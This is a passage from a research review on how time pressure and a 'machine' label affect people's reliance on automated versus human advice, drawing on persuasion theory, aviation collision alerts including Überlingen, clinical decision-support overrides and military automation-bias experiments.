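Some evidence suggests that people weigh an aid's accuracy against their own when they have the information to do so. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) told participants how accurate an algorithm was, and gave them training and feedback so that they could assess their own skill. Across three experiments, being able to compare the two accuracies encouraged participants to rely on the algorithm selectively.

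*Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* analysed air traffic control decisions by 24 people, who judged whether pairs of aircraft would come too close to each other. Each person made 2,400 decisions, some alone and some with an aid that was right 90% of the time. Strickland and colleagues describe two ways in which advice can affect the rates at which evidence builds up in an accumulation model. It can slow the build-up of evidence *against* the recommended answer, so that the person hesitates to contradict it but still has to find support for it. Or it can act as evidence for that answer, pushing the person directly towards it.

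*Automated decision aids* (2023) found that people mostly treated a 75% reliable aid as an advisor. With a 95% reliable aid, they also used the advice as direct evidence, and people who did this more tended to report more trust in the aid. Strickland and colleagues conclude that people begin to use advice as direct evidence once the aid is more reliable than they are. This is close to the rule that the aid's reliability (*q*) should exceed the person's own (*s*). If people apply the rule to how reliable they are when hurried, a deadline could lead them to treat a mediocre aid the way they normally treat an excellent one.

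When time pressure makes people less accurate, it can be sensible for them to defer more to advice. But their lower accuracy can explain why they defer more only if they notice that they are making more mistakes. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment were about equally confident with and without the ten-second timer, so they may not have noticed.

### The time it takes to use advice

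Using advice also takes time, which gives hurried people a reason to ignore it. Suppose a worker with a long queue can decide a case alone in 40 seconds and is right 65% of the time. Reading and adopting an advisor's report takes 50 seconds and gives the right answer 75% of the time. The report makes her more likely to be right on any single case, but she gets 0.98 cases right per minute without it and only 0.90 with it. If she is judged on the number of cases she gets right, she should skip the report. If the advice were instead a one-word verdict that she could adopt in 10 seconds, she should use it.

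Checking advice takes longer than reading it. In the air traffic experiments, people who answered correctly despite wrong advice took longer than they did on matching decisions without an aid. Someone who has time to read the advice but not to check it can either accept or disregard it. The review *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* describes overload as worst when people have to evaluate machine-generated options or interpret complex output under time pressure.

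Whether people see advice before or after giving their own answer affects how much work they do. In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people in the group with a mixture of arrangements took 60 seconds without timers when the AI's recommendation came first and 95 when they had to answer before seeing it. With timers, they took 43 and 66 seconds. Advice that comes first can replace some of a person's own work, so a hurried person who could choose would have reason to use it and to skip advice that comes later, which adds work.

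These demands are the same for human and machine advice of equal length and speed, so they give no reason to expect the label to have an effect.

### Cognitive load and learning about the advisor

Like a deadline, cognitive load limits how much thought people can give to advice, but it occupies the mind without shortening the time. One experiment on load seems to support the idea that people who can't think carefully favour machines. De Marco, Indraccolo and colleagues (2025), in the conference poster *Trust in AI Under Pressure*, gave participants 36 practical, moral and entertainment dilemmas. For each, participants chose between an answer credited to an AI and one credited to a human expert, with the labels assigned at random. People who had to memorise an eight-digit string before each dilemma put more trust in the answers credited to the AI.

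This study compares the labels directly, but the abstract gives no percentages and no number of participants. People who are busy remembering digits may also choose more randomly, which would push their choices towards an even split. If participants normally chose the AI 35% of the time, for example, random choices could raise that to 42% without anyone trusting the AI more. The result would be much more informative if people under load chose the AI more than half the time. The result also conflicts with the experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which cognitive load had no effect on trust in an algorithm.

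Load may also affect what people learn about an advisor over time. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how people update their trust from one decision to the next, and reports evidence that load affects only some of the routes by which trust changes. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) argues that researchers should measure the failure to revise a belief about an AI separately from revising it too slowly.

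Both papers bear on the accuracy comparison, because people have to learn *q* from experience. A hurried person may not notice that the advice was wrong, or may notice but have no time to think about what the mistake means. This could indirectly favour machines, though no experiment has tested it. If people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a human's, as Dietvorst and colleagues suspected, then failing to notice mistakes would preserve more trust in machines than in humans, and time pressure would increase acceptance of machine-labelled advice more.

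### Results that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about what a deadline does to the gap between machine-labelled and human-labelled advice of equal quality:

| Explanation | Predicted effect of a deadline |
|---|---|
| People are more cautious about machine advice | Aversion to the machine may shrink, at most to zero |
| Machine advice has an additional head start | A preference for the machine grows |
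| People compare the advisor's accuracy with their own | The machine gains only if people think the human was rushed |
| Advice takes time to read and check | Long advice loses ground under both labels |

The most useful experiment would vary the advisor's label, the participants' deadline, and what participants believe about the human advisor's time. Experimenters would tell everyone that both advisors are right 75% of the time, then tell some participants that the human had unlimited time and others that the human faced the same deadline. If the deadline shifts people toward the machine's advice only when they were told the human was rushed, they are probably comparing accuracies. If hurried people follow the machine more than an equally accurate human who had plenty of time, neither the accuracy comparison nor the loss of extra caution can explain the difference.

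Response times could show whether people prefer machine-labelled advice because the label gives it a head start in the decision. According to *Perceptual bias is reduced with longer reaction times during visual discrimination*, the diffusion model predicts that a moderate head start has almost no effect on decisions slower than the median, because the evidence gathered by then outweighs it. A preference caused by a head start should therefore appear mostly in the fastest answers. If the preference is just as strong in the slow ones, the label is more likely to be changing how people weigh the evidence.

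## What people assume about machines when they see the label

If people give advice more weight because it carries a machine label, the reason must be something they already believe about machines. A physician who sees "Normal ECG" may believe that computers are accurate, or that they can't make careless mistakes, and accept the reading without looking closely at the trace. A deadline should make this shortcut more tempting. Psychologists first developed this idea about human sources, such as experts and celebrities.

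### Judging a message by its source

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. People on the central route think through the arguments, while people on the peripheral route rely on a simple cue, such as the speaker's expertise. When a Treasury Secretary proposes a tax reform, for example, one person might consult tax attorneys and recalculate her own taxes under the new rules, while another supports the plan because she finds the Secretary credible. Such cues influence people more when they are less motivated or less able to examine the arguments.

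Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes much the same prediction. People can apply a learned rule, such as "experts know best", or examine the evidence systematically. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, list time pressure among the conditions in which people tend to rely on cues alone. The model also describes when people stop thinking. They try the easy method first, and examine the evidence only if the cue leaves them less confident than they want to be and they are able to go on.

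If people stop checking advice once they are confident enough, a deadline could create a preference for machines by lowering the confidence they require. Suppose a physician wants to be 90% confident before she signs off an ECG. A computer's reading makes her 80% confident and a colleague's note makes her 70% confident, so in both cases she studies the trace herself. When patients are waiting, she settles for 75%, so she accepts the computer's reading unchecked but still checks the colleague's. If she settled for 65%, she would accept both unchecked, and the preference would disappear.

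Ratneshwar and Chaiken (1991), in *Comprehension's Role in Persuasion*, tested the prediction about time. They described a novel product, credited it to an expert or a novice inventor, and in one study varied how long people could look at the description. People who had too little time to understand it well relied on the inventor's expertise, which made no difference to those who understood it better. The hypothesis about hurried people requires the same interaction between source and time, but with a machine and a person in place of an expert and a novice.

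Experiments on sped-up advertisements have had less consistent results. *Time compression, response opportunity, and persuasion* (Moore et al., 1986) found that speeding up an advertisement made the quality of its message matter less and the credibility of its source matter more. *The Effects of Time Compressed Advertising on Brand Attitude Judgments* (Hausknecht, 1986) repeated an earlier experiment of this kind with a corrected design. Speed again interfered with people's processing of the message, but they did not pay more attention to other cues, so people who can't follow an argument don't necessarily rely on its source instead.

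Other well-known experiments varied people's motivation rather than their time. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* that using celebrity rather than ordinary endorsers made more difference to students who had little stake in the product. A physician in a crowded emergency department has a large stake and little time, so this result is a weaker guide to her behaviour.

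A source can also influence people who think carefully. In an experiment that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, participants read about a new answering machine in a text credited to either *Consumer Reports* or a Kmart pamphlet. People who thought their opinion hardly mattered relied on the source, however good or bad the arguments were. People who thought it mattered paid attention to the arguments, but when these were ambiguous, the source affected how they interpreted them. A machine label might likewise affect how a physician reads an ambiguous ECG. It would then sway even a physician with plenty of time, and a deadline would add less to its influence.

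Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue that there is one route to persuasion, not two. If they are right, a label may simply be evidence that people can take in quickly, so people in a hurry would still have reason to favour it.

### The machine heuristic

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar and his co-authors have studied the machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines are accurate, objective and free of bias. Its content varies from study to study. In Sundar and Kim's *Machine Heuristic* (2019), which concerned private information, it is the belief that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans.

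Heuristics are hard to measure. Banks (2024) explains in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* that researchers can't observe a heuristic directly, and that asking people about it can trigger it. One way around this is to measure how strongly people hold the belief behind the heuristic and check whether the label affects only those who hold it.

Sundar and Kim had 160 people book a flight through either a machine or a human chat agent, which then asked for their credit card details. They used five statements about interacting with machines to measure participants' belief in the heuristic. Strong believers were more willing than weak believers to give the machine their details, but the two groups were equally willing to give them to the human. Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* reports that the type of agent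 made no difference among people who did not believe in the heuristic. This suggests that the label works by triggering a belief people already hold. However, participants only reported what they intended to do, and someone who trusts a machine not to misuse a card number may not trust it to read an ECG.

Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a more general measure. They wrote the items from an open-ended survey of 270 people, gave them to 448 others to see which ones went together, and confirmed the structure with another 411. This produced a seven-item scale and six groups of words that people associate with machines: expert, efficient, fair, complex, rigid and superfluous. Because "rigid" and "superfluous" are unfavourable, a machine label can bring negative ideas to mind as well.

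The label may be losing its effect on most people. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a tweet from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. In the full sample, the source had no significant effect on how credible, objective or accurate participants found the tweet. People who endorsed the machine heuristic gave more favourable ratings, and the source made a difference only among those who endorsed it strongly. Jung and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs confirmation. Their scale for the machine heuristic may partly measure a general readiness to believe what one reads.

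### The belief that machines are accurate

Some people say that AI can't be wrong. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* (Klichowski, 2020) describes an online experiment in which 1,500 people imagined a police officer in a room with six others, one of them a terrorist who would kill everyone in a minute. The officer had only a face-scanning app, invented for the study, which showed how many Facebook friends each person had and how often they posted. Persons C and F were average on both counts, so nothing pointed to either.

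Half of the participants chose a suspect without help. Klichowski reports that "in principle, none of them" picked C or F. The most common choice was E, who posted most often, with 34%. The other half learned that an AI had named C. In this group, C was the most common choice with 35%, and 24% chose E.

Klichowski then asked the people who had chosen C why they did so, and all of them said that they trusted AI. One had assumed that "artificial intelligence makes no mistakes", which is a clear example of the machine heuristic. Another wrote that it "has access to virtually everything on the net", a reason that would also apply to a colleague who had seen more of the evidence. People may also have thought of their reasons only when Klichowski asked.

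In a second experiment, 55 people, nearly all of them young women, watched a humanoid robot spend about ten seconds on the same data and then name C. More than 85% agreed with it. When the researchers told them afterwards that the choice made no sense, they replied that the robot must have known something humans could not.

These experiments show that people will follow a machine's hint and choose an answer they would hardly ever choose alone. But as Klichowski acknowledges, nobody received the same hint from a person, so the machine label may not have been responsible. Participants had so little information that they might have followed a hint from anyone. The experiments also provide little evidence about time pressure, because the one-minute deadline applied to the imaginary officer and not to the participants.

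### The belief that machines are fast

People judge an answer partly by how long it took. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 people in total. In the third, 486 people rated the accuracy of sales forecasts that a colleague or an algorithm had supposedly made quickly or slowly. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

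| | Fast answer | Slow answer |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |
| Human colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm's advantage | 1.57 | −0.16 |

Participants rated the algorithm as much more accurate than the human advisor when both answered fast, but not when both answered slowly. This matters for the hypothesis about hurried people because a deadline often forces the advisor to answer fast too. A colleague's instant opinion on an ECG might look careless, whereas people don't expect software to need time. A deadline could therefore shift people towards the machine even if it didn't change their own thinking. The ratings are only suggestive, though, because they measure perceived accuracy and the participants were not in a hurry.

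Efendić and colleagues explain the pattern by how difficult people think the task is for each source. Participants took a slow answer as a sign of effort, whether it came from a human or an algorithm. Most thought that forecasting was hard for a human (81%) and easy for an algorithm (79%). The more effort they saw in a human's forecast, the better they thought it was, but effort didn't affect their opinion of an algorithm's. This fits the experiments in Dolan's (2025) *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones*, where people saw slow thinking as more reliable even when fast thinking was just as accurate. Efendić and colleagues' account explains why a delay doesn't improve people's opinion of an algorithm's forecast, but not why it lowers it. They suggest that people may take slowness for a sign of a bug, but did not test this.

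Slowness also affected choices. In the last study, 200 people each picked three football predictions to count towards a bonus, and 63.5% of their picks were ones the algorithm had made in under 3 seconds rather than in 11 to 13. But the effect is not entirely robust. When Efendić and colleagues told people how hard each prediction was, speed made no significant difference to their ratings of the algorithm. In a supplementary study, people rated an algorithm of average expertise as more accurate when it was slow.

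Later experiments also found advantages to slower responses. In a laboratory experiment in which 116 students took advice from an AI with money at stake, longer response times were associated with less algorithm aversion. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* describes an experiment by Tan and Nov, presented in 2026, in which 240 people used a chatbot that replied after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who got two-second replies rated them as less thoughtful and less useful, and many of those who waited interpreted the pause as thinking. The delay did not significantly change how they used the chatbot. Perhaps people regard a forecast as a quick calculation but think giving advice in prose takes effort, even for a machine, so an instant answer may seem careless.

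In *A system's response time and its psychological consequences* (Maastricht University), Efendić suggests that managers could adjust the response times of accurate algorithms so that staff trust them more. The same adjustment would also raise trust in inaccurate algorithms.

### Why a single error can cost a machine so much

People who believe that machines make no mistakes can also turn against them, because one mistake disproves that belief. This may partly explain why people in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies abandoned a model after seeing it err. They could have done so without any prejudice against machines.

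Suppose that a physician is 90% sure her ECG software is excellent, meaning right 99% of the time, and allows a 10% chance that it is poor, meaning right 60% of the time. She is also 90% sure that a colleague is competent, or right 85% of the time, and allows a 10% chance that he is right only 60% of the time. Then she sees each of them make one mistake. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the software is excellent is now

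$$P(\text{excellent}\mid\text{error})=\frac{0.9\times0.01}{0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.4}\approx0.18$$

Suppose a worker sees her software and her colleague each make a mistake. Excellent software would almost never make one, so she concludes that hers is probably poor, and the accuracy she expects from it falls from 95% to 67%. Competent colleagues make mistakes fairly often, so the accuracy she expects from him falls only from about 83% to 79%. She now trusts her colleague more than the software.

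This happens only if people recognise the mistake. Participants in Klichowski's robot experiment kept defending the robot because they could not check its answer. An ECG reading is often just as hard to check on the spot, so a physician could keep believing in the software after many errors.

### Who gets the blame

A physician deciding whether to send a patient home may also wonder how she would explain the decision if the patient came back worse. She might find "The computer read it as normal" easier to defend than "I thought it looked fine".

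A physician who expects less blame for following a machine into a mistake than for making her own could have a reason to defer to a machine that is probably wrong. In an earlier example, an unhurried physician who disagreed with her advisor had a 35% chance of being wrong if she kept her own answer and a 65% chance if she switched. Suppose she expects 100 units of blame for a mistake of her own and 50 for one she makes by following the machine. Her expected blame is then 35 units if she keeps her answer and 32.5 if she switches, so switching protects her better even though it is worse for the patient.

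There is little evidence on whether machines protect people from blame. Milella and Cabitza (2026) discuss institutions that justify decisions by citing a computer's output instead of an accountable person's judgment. Doing so would be pointless if the output gave no protection, but their argument is conceptual and doesn't measure blame.

By contrast, *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), a book based on experiments with 5,904 people, reports that delegating work to AI tends to concentrate responsibility higher up the chain of command. One likely reason is that a machine can't take the blame as an employee can. People might hold the hospital responsible because it bought the software, which would protect the physician. Or they might see her as the person who delegated the reading, in which case she would bear more blame than if she had relied on a colleague, who could share it.

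Nothing here directly compares the blame people expect for following a wrong machine, following a wrong colleague and trusting their own wrong judgment. It is also unclear why a deadline would make following the machine easier to defend than following the colleague, since "I had no time to check" is an equally good excuse for both.

### When the label counts against the machine

The two-route theories predict that hurried people will rely more on the label, but not whether the label will make them favour the machine. Suppose that people judge advice by combining what they expect from its source with what they can see for themselves, and that the source's share of the judgment is *w*. When two pieces of advice differ only in their label, the difference in how people judge them is

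$$\text{gap}=w\times(\text{expected from machine}-\text{expected from human})$$

If a deadline raises *w* from 0.3 to 0.6, it doubles the gap, whichever source the person favours. Someone who expects the machine to be right 80% of the time and the human 70% favours the machine by 3 points without a deadline and by 6 with one. If they instead expect the machine to be right only 50% of the time, they favour the human by 6 points without a deadline and by 12 with one.

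Banks describes distrust as people's usual starting attitude to robots, though they may overcome it once they see that a robot is useful. Zehnle and colleagues found that, on average, people favoured the human over the machine when the human was an expert.

People can also choose the rule that suits them. Chaiken and Ledgerwood give the example of someone who thinks "experts know best" when an expert supports her values, but "outgroup sources can't be trusted" when the expert's position threatens her identity. A physician who takes pride in reading ECGs might only remember that computers miss subtle signs when the software's reading differs from hers.

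One of van Rossum's results is hard to reconcile with this account. People who had enough time leaned against the AI's weaker advice. If this came from a general distrust of machines, the tendency should have grown stronger under time pressure, but it weakened. Perhaps people had kept track of the AI's errors, which takes thought, and time pressure interfered with that.

An experiment could test whether the label acts as a cue by measuring people's beliefs about machines before they see any advice, then giving half of them a deadline. If it does, the deadline should make people who trust machines follow machine-labelled advice more, relative to human-labelled advice, and people who distrust machines follow it less. An experiment that averaged the two groups might find no interaction between label and deadline, even though the deadline had strengthened the label's effect on nearly everyone.

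## Evidence from aviation, medicine and the military

Pilots, physicians and soldiers sometimes have only seconds to decide, and people may die if they get it wrong, whereas bad advice about a song chart or an alien's medicine in a laboratory study harms nobody. They also work under rules. A pilot who obeys a collision alert at once may trust the machine, or she may only be doing what the law and her training require. If she is only following the rules, her obedience is not evidence that hurried people prefer advice from machines.

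### Collision alerts in the cockpit

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, usually called TCAS, that tracks nearby aircraft without help from the ground. According to the *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022), it gives two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory comes 20 to 48 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and warns the crew to get ready and look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before that point and gives the crew a vertical manoeuvre, such as "climb" or "descend".

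SKYbrary's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* explains that when both aircraft have the system, the two units exchange data and choose complementary manoeuvres. A pilot who overrules the alert may therefore steer towards where the other aircraft is going. Pilots don't have this reason to obey ordinary advice. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height and each can climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If one climbs and the other descends, the gap between them grows by 50 feet every second, but if both descend, it doesn't grow.

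This happened over Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were flying at the same level on crossing paths. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the system's alert in the Tupolev was to climb. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, the Boeing's crew followed their own alert, and both aircraft descended until they collided. All 71 people on board died. This timeline comes from the German accident investigators, in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

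| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | Crew starts to descend; alert to climb | Alert to descend |
| 34 | | Pilot starts to descend |
| 33 | Copilot points out the alert; captain answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
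| 22 | | Alert to descend faster |
| 13 | | Crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | Alert to climb faster; copilot points it out again | |

Only the Tupolev's crew received conflicting advice from a human and a machine, and they followed the human half a minute before the collision. No controller gave the Boeing's pilots a contrary instruction, so their response doesn't show that they trusted the machine over a human.

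The crew's reasons for obeying the controller had little to do with what they thought of machines in general. The controller spoke first, and the crew had already begun to descend when the alert sounded. The BFU assumes that they would have followed the alert if he had not spoken first. His second instruction seemed to confirm the first. Controllers' instructions are also normally binding, so obeying him was itself a kind of mandated deference.

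The crew's manuals contradicted each other. One paragraph prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS alert, while another described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions and TCAS as an aid for when the crew had no contact with the ground. The pilots had attended a course on TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator. The best reason to obey an alert was that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite one, and the captain may not have known this.

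The copilot who supported following the machine's advice had no official role on that flight and was sitting behind the captain. His two remarks had no effect. Rank inside the cockpit probably affected the outcome, and an experiment with a lone participant and a screen would not reproduce that influence.

A similar case preceded Überlingen. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people between them received correct alerts over Japan, but a trainee controller gave one of them a conflicting instruction. The aircraft missed each other by 35 feet, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012).

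### The rule that alerts come first

Three months after Überlingen, the BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow an alert whatever the controller says. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) now requires pilots to follow the alert immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* sets out the same rule for Britain. The captain still has a duty under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* to take whatever action will best avert a collision.

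The case for the rule rests on what the system can detect. According to a safety notice reported by FlightGlobal, a controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate than the system on board, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The notice also warns pilots not to rely on their eyes, because they may have spotted the wrong aircraft. At Überlingen, the controller gave the Tupolev's crew the wrong direction for the Boeing, and their navigator thought it would pass beneath them.

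Researchers can learn almost nothing about the effect of the machine label from pilots who follow an alert, because the law now requires them to follow it. They would presumably follow a human's voice just as quickly if the law gave that voice priority. Cases of disobedience are more informative because they show how far a rule and a deadline of a few seconds can get people to defer.

### How often pilots comply

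In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined radar data covering more than nine million flight hours in European airspace. They found 1,176 initial alerts lasting at least eight seconds, and measured what each aircraft did next.

They judged compliance in two ways. Under the strict method, a pilot complies if the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed, which for a climb alert is 1,500 feet per minute with a tolerance of 300. The adjusted method also accounts for what was physically possible. The pilot has five seconds to react, and then her vertical speed should change by about 483 feet per minute every second. A pilot who was descending at 1,000 feet per minute when the climb alert sounded could at best be climbing at about 450 feet per minute eight seconds later. With the tolerance, she complies if she is climbing at more than about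 150 feet per minute at that point.

| | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, strict method | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Followed, adjusted method | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Followed weakly, adjusted method | 31.4% | 28.4% |

Together, the last two rows show that at least 82% of pilots were moving in the right direction by either point. Most of those who fell short responded too slowly or too gently, and few seem to have rejected the alert. Responses were worse for alerts to climb or descend. Fewer than a third of pilots followed these correctly under either method, about 40% followed them weakly, and around 5% did the opposite.

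A crew can respond correctly and still fail the strict test. The Boeing at Überlingen took 12 to 14 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, and the BFU concluded that its crew had reacted correctly. After eight seconds, the strict test would probably have marked them as not complying. The radar data also updated only every four seconds, so the timing of every response is imprecise.

Simulator results also depend on how compliance is measured. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of the time an alert was active, but complied fully in only 68% of runs.

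Michalski and Drozdowski did not study why pilots failed to comply. Lack of practice may be one reason. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*, which drew 3,800 responses from pilots in 90 countries, found that training covered some of the more demanding alerts only about 30% of the time. Another may be that pilots believe what they see. EASA's *SIB 2013-11R1* (2013), a bulletin from the European aviation regulator, warns that some crews may read their manuals as permission to disregard an alert based on their own view of the situation.

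The radar study counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which a deadline is enough to make people do what a machine tells them. But it can't measure the interaction between label and deadline. It includes no pilots who received the same alerts from a person, and no unhurried pilots, because the alert and the deadline arrive together.

### Diagnostic advice to clinicians

Physicians usually have no such rule. An emergency physician who signs an ECG marked "normal" is free to reject the reading, so her deference comes from her own judgment, habits or lack of time.

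In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, the label on the advice made no significant difference to physicians' accuracy. This is evidence against a large label effect, at least when physicians are reading X-rays for a study. The experiment did not compare rushed with unrushed physicians, so it doesn't show how the label affects accuracy on a busy shift.

The wording of advice can matter even when its source stays the same. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, gave 438 clinicians and 516 laypeople summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about men in mental health emergencies. Participants decided whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers varied the men's race and religion at random. Without AI advice, neither affected the decisions. When a biased AI recommended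 calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men, both groups followed it. When the same bias appeared only as a flag for risk of violence, with no recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased.

Unlike the recommendation, the flag didn't specify what to do, so people had to think a little more before deciding. That seems to have been enough to protect their decisions from the biased advice. A deadline might remove this protection, because a hurried person could start to treat a flag as an instruction. Adam and colleagues did not test this. They also did not include a human advisor, whose biased recommendations might have been just as persuasive.

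More recent studies have examined advice from language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult correct ChatGPT recommendations for all six cases. The other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the cases. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning after statistical adjustment.

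The 14-point gap is substantial for physicians who had been taught about AI's limits, but it is harder to say how much of it is overreliance, because both groups had ChatGPT. The gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of correct advice on the same cases. A group working without ChatGPT would separate the two. The physicians also averaged twelve and a half minutes per case, far more than the few seconds that some ECGs get.

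### Alerts that clinicians override

Busy clinicians do not defer to machines as a matter of course, since they override most of the warnings that prescribing software shows them. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

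Overriding an alert can be the right decision. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 52.6%. The researchers judged 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate. If the sample is representative, clinicians inappropriately overrode about a quarter of all alerts, and slightly more than a quarter of alerts did not warrant changing the prescription.

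Clinicians who see many pointless alerts learn that the next one is probably pointless too. This fits the idea that people compare an advisor's accuracy with their own. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017), Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accepted fewer alerts as they received more of them, especially repeated ones. They found no evidence that workload alone made a difference. This counts against the idea that physicians in a busy clinic defer more to the machine, although workload is not the same as a deadline.

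High override rates seem to conflict with the ECG case and with the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which medical students missed more prescribing errors when the checking software gave no alert, but saving time could explain all three. Dismissing an alert takes a click, while acting on it may mean looking up an interaction, choosing another drug and rewriting the order. Agreeing with a normal ECG reading or with a checker that gives no alert takes no time. A hurried clinician who always took the quickest course would therefore override alerts, sign normal readings and never notice what the software had missed.

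If this is right, time pressure could appear to increase or reduce deference to machines, depending on the software observed. Neither result would show an effect of the machine label, because people would probably also ignore a colleague who kept interrupting with warnings about minor drug interactions and believe one who called out "looks normal".

### Random advice about whom to kill

Military planners worry about the same problem with weapons. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people accept an AI's advice in a simulated drone strike. Before starting, participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation left by a drone strike. They were asked to take the task seriously, because sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths.

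On each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its answer, and the participant could change their own before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed on half the trials, regardless of whether the participant's first answer was correct. Participants did not know this and were never told whether they or the robot had been right.

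| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 US adults online |
| Correct on first answer | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants changed their answers only about 1% or 2% of the time, so the reversals were not just second thoughts.

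The reversals lowered accuracy because the robot's advice was random. When someone who is right 72% of the time disagrees with a random advisor, the advisor is right only 28% of the time. If participants in the first experiment had reversed 58.3% of their answers regardless of whether they were right, their accuracy after a disagreement would have been about 46%. It was 53.8%, so they could still sometimes tell when to keep their answer. Confidence helped them do so. Those who kept their answer had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100, and those who switched had rated theirs at 49.

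(The same calculation for the second experiment gives about 45%, which is higher than the reported 41.3%. Participants' first answers may have been more accurate than average on the trials where the robot disagreed.)

The losses also occurred in only half of the trials. Accuracy hardly changed when the robot agreed, so in the first experiment as a whole it fell from about 72% to about 63%.

Participants had some reason to switch, because they believed the robot was better at the task. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at 3.78 on a scale from 1 to 5 and their own at 2.85. But they had little basis for this belief. The robot had said that it could process such images but might make mistakes, and it had agreed with each student's answer in a practice round. The machine heuristic may explain why they rated it higher than themselves.

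Holbrook and colleagues can't confirm this, because no participant received advice from a person. A confident stranger introduced as an image analyst might have persuaded just as many participants. Making the machine seem more human had little effect. In the second experiment, participants reversed their decisions 67.9% of the time with an animated humanoid robot and 65.1% with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box.

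Participants also faced no deadline. They saw the photographs only briefly, which limited their evidence, but could then take as long as they liked to decide. This matters for the hypothesis because a person with little evidence has good reason to defer even without time pressure. The result is therefore closer to the findings on hard questions than to those on time pressure.

### Human and AI advice in a military task

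In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn included a human advisor, which the drone experiments lacked. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice credited to either a human analyst or an AI. They also varied the advisor's stated competence.

The effect of the label depended on how much people knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to the AI's advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill tend to overrate themselves.

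An average across everyone would have hidden much of this variation, which also makes it risky to apply results from the general public to soldiers, who may have extensive experience with a particular system or only a short course. Horowitz and Kahn varied the source of the advice but not the time available, so their experiment adds to the evidence on the label's effect but doesn't show whether time pressure changes it. The experiments on convoy routes had the same limitation.

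### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified both aircraft as incoming missiles.

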